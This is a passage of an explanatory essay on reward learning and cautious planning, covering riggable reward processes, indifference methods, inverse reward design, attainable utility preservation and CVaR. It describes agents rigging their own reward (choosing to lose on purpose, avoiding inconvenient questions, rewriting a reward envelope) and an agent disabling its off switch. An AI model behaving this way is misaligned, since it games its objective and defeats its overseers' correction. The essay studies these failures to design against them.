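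Their example of this gap uses two opposite reward functions, "White wins" and "Black wins". A coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each reward function has a probability of ½ of becoming its goal whether or not it does this, so the mean reward function stays balanced and the process is unriggable. The agent still chooses to reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games but can always lose, reversing the goal raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

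Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid, where each agent had to learn whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money was worth 10 if "banker" was right, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 if "doctor" was right, and each turn had a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent initially gave the two careers even odds, then adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. For a second agent, the right career was whatever the mother would say if asked, even if the agent never asked her. This counterfactual rule makes the learning process uninfluenceable, and the experimenters used the rule to define the correct reward.

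| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (the agent knows this) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (the agent knows this) | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

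In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, although going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because it expects an inconvenient answer.

The counterfactual rule works in other settings too. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own reward instead. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is told to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been turned on. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and they give up the freedom to correct the process later.

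Armstrong's earlier proposal, *Proper value learning through indifference*, allows the agent's utility function to change while the agent runs. At each change, the agent receives a constant compensation that makes its expected total the same as if it had kept the old function, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent the change. A commenter objected that such an agent passively lets other people, possibly including saboteurs, change its values instead of trying to learn values itself. Armstrong replied that the agent would be compensated only for changes made through approved processes.

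The compensation also removes the value of information about the goal, since the agent gains nothing from having a better goal. Armstrong suggests that a separate module could supply a controlled desire to improve its values. Without such a module, an indifferent agent that starts with a symmetric prior has no reason to ask about θ, so its actions stay tied until someone else breaks the tie.

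## What happens where the evidence says nothing?

Evidence about what people want usually covers only some features of an outcome. The agent learns whether to increase or decrease those features, but the expected values still cancel for the others.

### One weight learned, one unknown

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a hallway full of vases. The reward for an outcome is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ is the number of parcels delivered and φ₂ is the change in the number of intact vases. The two weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, like many priors that researchers use. The robot has watched people who wanted parcels delivered, but none of them had to choose between outcomes with different numbers of intact vases.

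The likelihood of this evidence D depends only on w₁, so the posterior splits into two parts:

P(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ [P(w₁) L(D | w₁)] × P(w₂).

w₂ keeps its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose w₁ now has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The robot can deliver a parcel carefully, with features (1, 0), or take a shortcut that breaks ten vases, with features (1, −10).

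| Option | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful route (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut (1, −10) | 1 | √(0.5² + 10²) ≈ 10.01 |

This posterior is no longer sign-symmetric, but it stays the same if only w₂ changes sign, so vases drop out of the mean reward function.

A robot that maximises the mean is therefore indifferent between the two routes. If the shortcut saves 0.01 worth of electricity, the robot breaks the vases. If it saves nothing, the choice depends on a tie-breaking rule such as "take the first option on the list". Yet the size of w₂ averages 0.80, so breaking ten vases harms people by about 8 on average if they value vases, and benefits them by as much if they want them gone. Asking someone first would be worth about 4, but there may be nobody to ask.

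The essay *All I know is Goodhart* describes the general case. If the true reward is a known proxy plus an unknown part with a symmetric distribution, the unknown part cancels, so the agent "will blindly maximise the proxy".

The robot's choice is reasonable given its beliefs. We object to the shortcut because we know that hardly anyone wants their vases broken, and the robot's prior leaves this out. Even a weak link between the weights would change its choice. If the prior gave w₁ and w₂ a correlation of 0.1, learning that w₁ has mean 1 would raise the mean of w₂ to 0.1, and breaking ten vases would then lower the expected reward by 1. But designers can't foresee every feature that matters, so some researchers have looked for rules that make an agent avoid large effects without knowing whether they are good or bad.

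### Penalising uncertainty

One such rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

score = mean − k × standard deviation.

With k = 1, the careful route scores 0.5 and the shortcut scores −9.0. When the means are equal, the careful route scores higher for any k above 0.

When k is above 2, the robot leaves the parcel where it is. Doing nothing has features (0, 0), so it scores 0 with no uncertainty, while the careful route scores 1 − 0.5k, which is then negative.

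The rule also penalizes an option for the chance that it turns out better than expected. Suppose a free lottery ticket pays 10 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. Its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so at k = 2 it scores −5, and the agent refuses the ticket even though it can't lose anything by accepting.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem because it depends only on the worst outcomes. At the 10% level, it is the average reward over the worst 10% of cases, so the free ticket scores 0, the same as refusing it. For a Gaussian distribution, CVaR at this level equals the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations, which gives 0.12 for the careful route and −16.6 for the shortcut.

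### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A stricter rule chooses the action with the best worst case:

maxₐ min_{w ∈ W} [w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a)],

where W is the set of weights that the agent considers plausible. The choice of W can matter as much as the evidence. In the example, suppose W contains all weights within a certain number of standard deviations of their means.

| Weights in W | Careful route | Shortcut | Do nothing | Choice |
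|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | −9.5 | 0 | Careful route |
| Within 2 | 0 | −20 | 0 | Careful route or nothing |
| Within 3 | −0.5 | −30.5 | 0 | Nothing |

Adding a very improbable reward function to the candidates hardly changes their mean, but it can determine the worst case. This causes trouble when the agent builds W by sampling from its posterior. With 10 samples, the careful route's worst score averages 0.23. With 100 samples it averages −0.25, so the robot will usually stop delivering parcels just because it did more computation. But if W leaves out all weights under which vases are valuable, the rule doesn't protect them.

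A softer version keeps every candidate but shifts probability towards those that give low rewards. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, multiply the probability of each candidate by exp(−r/τ), where r is the reward it predicts, and then take the average. For a Gaussian distribution, the result is

mean − (standard deviation)² / τ.

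With τ = 10, the careful route scores 0.98 and the shortcut scores −9.0. The rule approaches the ordinary mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks.

Qiao and colleagues use the rule to score the steps in a language model's reasoning. They had the model produce 16 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest score. Without the shift towards low rewards, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks, about as much as results varied between training runs. Their problem also differs from the one with the vases because the errors have a known direction. The scores tend to be too high when the training labels come from a stronger model than the one being scored, so lowering them corrects a bias.

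### Terrain the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tested worst-case planning on a danger that was missing from training. In their method, a designer writes a proxy reward function with certain training maps in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about the true weights w:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × G(w)),

where G(w) is the expected true reward, under w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces on the training maps. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to the designer's choice of proxy. The training maps contain grass, dirt and target squares but no lava, so no proxy leads the robot across lava in training. Every lava weight makes the proxy equally probable, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior.

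Maximising the mean here could be worse than ignoring the lava, because the robot could come to prefer lava to dirt. Suppose the weights for all four terrains have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and every run has the same number of steps. Adding the same amount to the rewards for grass, dirt and target then changes nothing in training, so the robot learns only the differences between them. Suppose it learns that target is worth 0.9 more than dirt, and dirt 0.3 more than grass. The evidence doesn't change the sum of the three means, which stays at 0, so the means are 0.7 for target, −0.2 for dirt and −0.5 for grass. The mean for lava is also still 0, which is higher than the mean for dirt.

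Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward discards the uncertainty their method is meant to preserve. Their robot instead samples reward weights from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experimenters measured how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

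- **A lava feature:** the robot could recognise lava, but the designer's proxy had not taken it into account.
- **Two sensors:** both identified the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations:** the robot saw 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to examples of the three safe terrains, valuing target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2.
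- **A classifier:** the designer trained a program to label each square as target, dirt or grass, and applied the same values to its labels.

In the condition with two sensors, training reveals the total weight but not how it divides between them, so the possible splits are tied. If the prior treats the sensors alike, a square that looks like a target to one and grass to the other has a mean reward of 0.1, halfway between 0.7 and −0.5, which again beats dirt. A robot that plans for the worst case heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

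In the paper's bar charts, the worst-case planner entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. It avoided lava reliably when it had simple terrain features, and raw observations gave similar results. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The experiment had no robot that maximised the posterior mean, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning for the worst case.

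A preliminary test compared two ways of applying the rule. The robot can look for the worst weights for its whole route or for each step separately. Suppose it breaks a vase and later puts out a new one, and the weight on vases, w₂, can be anything from −1 to 1. Over the whole route the number of vases doesn't change, so the vases contribute 0. Step by step, the worst weight is 1 when the vase breaks and −1 when the new one appears, for a total of −2. The second method is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust in the test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because it needs only one sample that makes lava bad, while the first needs a sample that gives the worst value for every terrain at once.

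They acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including "a giant pot of gold". The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. For example, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what the designer wanted.

### What counts as the safe default?

These cautious rules also depend on which outcome the designer uses as the zero point. In the parcel example, doing nothing has features (0, 0), so leaving the vases alone carries no uncertainty. If the designer instead measures every feature relative to the shortcut, the shortcut's features become (0, 0) and the careful route's become (0, 10), because the careful route leaves ten more vases intact.

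Both means are still 0. But with weights within one standard deviation, the careful route's worst case is now −10, while the shortcut's is 0. A robot following the worst-case rule therefore breaks the vases, as does one that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each mean. Both rules favour whatever the designer treats as normal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points. The first gives the starting state a value of 0 under every candidate reward function, which tends to make the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. The second is the average of the features the robot met in training, which makes it try to recreate familiar conditions. The third compares each route with the whole range of possible routes. The training average worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and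 they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't require a posterior over the true reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a primary reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, which can be random. They penalise actions that change how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary goals:

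penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary function i by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The action ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the auxiliary functions.

The absolute value prevents the cancellation. Suppose the parcel robot has no further choices after its delivery, and its auxiliary functions have random weights drawn from the original prior. Breaking ten vases changes the value of each function by −10w₂, which averages 0, but the size of the change averages 8.0. If the penalty is averaged instead of summed, with a scale of 1 and a λ of 0.67, the careful route scores 0.47 and the shortcut −4.4.

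If the robot can still make choices later, the signed changes may not average 0 either, because losing an option lowers attainable value even under a symmetric prior. A designer could therefore penalise only decreases in value. Turner and colleagues also penalise increases, because an agent about to be switched off can achieve more by disabling the switch than by doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to that increase.

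They tested several versions in five small grid environments, usually with 30 auxiliary functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent was supposed to

- reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner for good;
- reach a goal without bumping into a person;
- leave its off switch alone;
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back;
- reach a goal without blocking a moving pallet.

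The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with doing nothing at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

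The last two rows show that AUP also depends on its default. An agent that compares the world with its starting state blocks the pallet, because the pallet's ordinary movement counts as a change. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted rescues the vase, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

The agent behaved well with as few as five random auxiliary functions. Turner and colleagues see this as evidence that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. If so, preserving its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even when the right goal isn't among them.

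Too strong a penalty stopped the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to 0 and made the penalty equal to the scale. The reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever reached it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for having no principled way to choose λ and no formal guarantee on how often the agent will cause harm. It also notes that the agent must compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary function.

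### What caution costs

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared cautious policies with policies that maximise the mean. Their method, QVIRL, approximates the posterior over the optimal value of each action with a Gaussian distribution. They tested it against ValueWalk, a slower method whose samples they treated as the true posterior, and AVRIL, an earlier approximation.

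They used 100 random 8 × 8 grids. The prior gave every square the same mean reward, −1, which they describe as a zero-mean prior with a time penalty. The agent saw five demonstrations of up to five steps, so the demonstrator visited at most 25 of the 64 squares. Each method produced one policy that maximised the mean and one that maximised CVaR at the 10% level. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy, both measured by the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior instead, so their scores can exceed 100.

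| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution raised QVIRL's score in the worst 10% of cases by only 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4, and lowered its posterior average by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A cautious policy depends on those extremes, so such errors harm it more. With ValueWalk, caution lowered the average by less, but it still raised the worst-case score by only 2.2.

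AVRIL gained far more from caution. Its posterior was overconfident and often wrong, and maximising its mean produced a policy worse than acting at random. The cautious policy scored higher in all three columns but still did much worse than the other methods.

The policy that was best for the true reward did badly under the posterior because it did not avoid squares that the demonstrations had left uncertain. Some of those squares were worth visiting, but a cautious agent would reject this policy because it could not tell from the demonstrations which squares were valuable and which were harmful.
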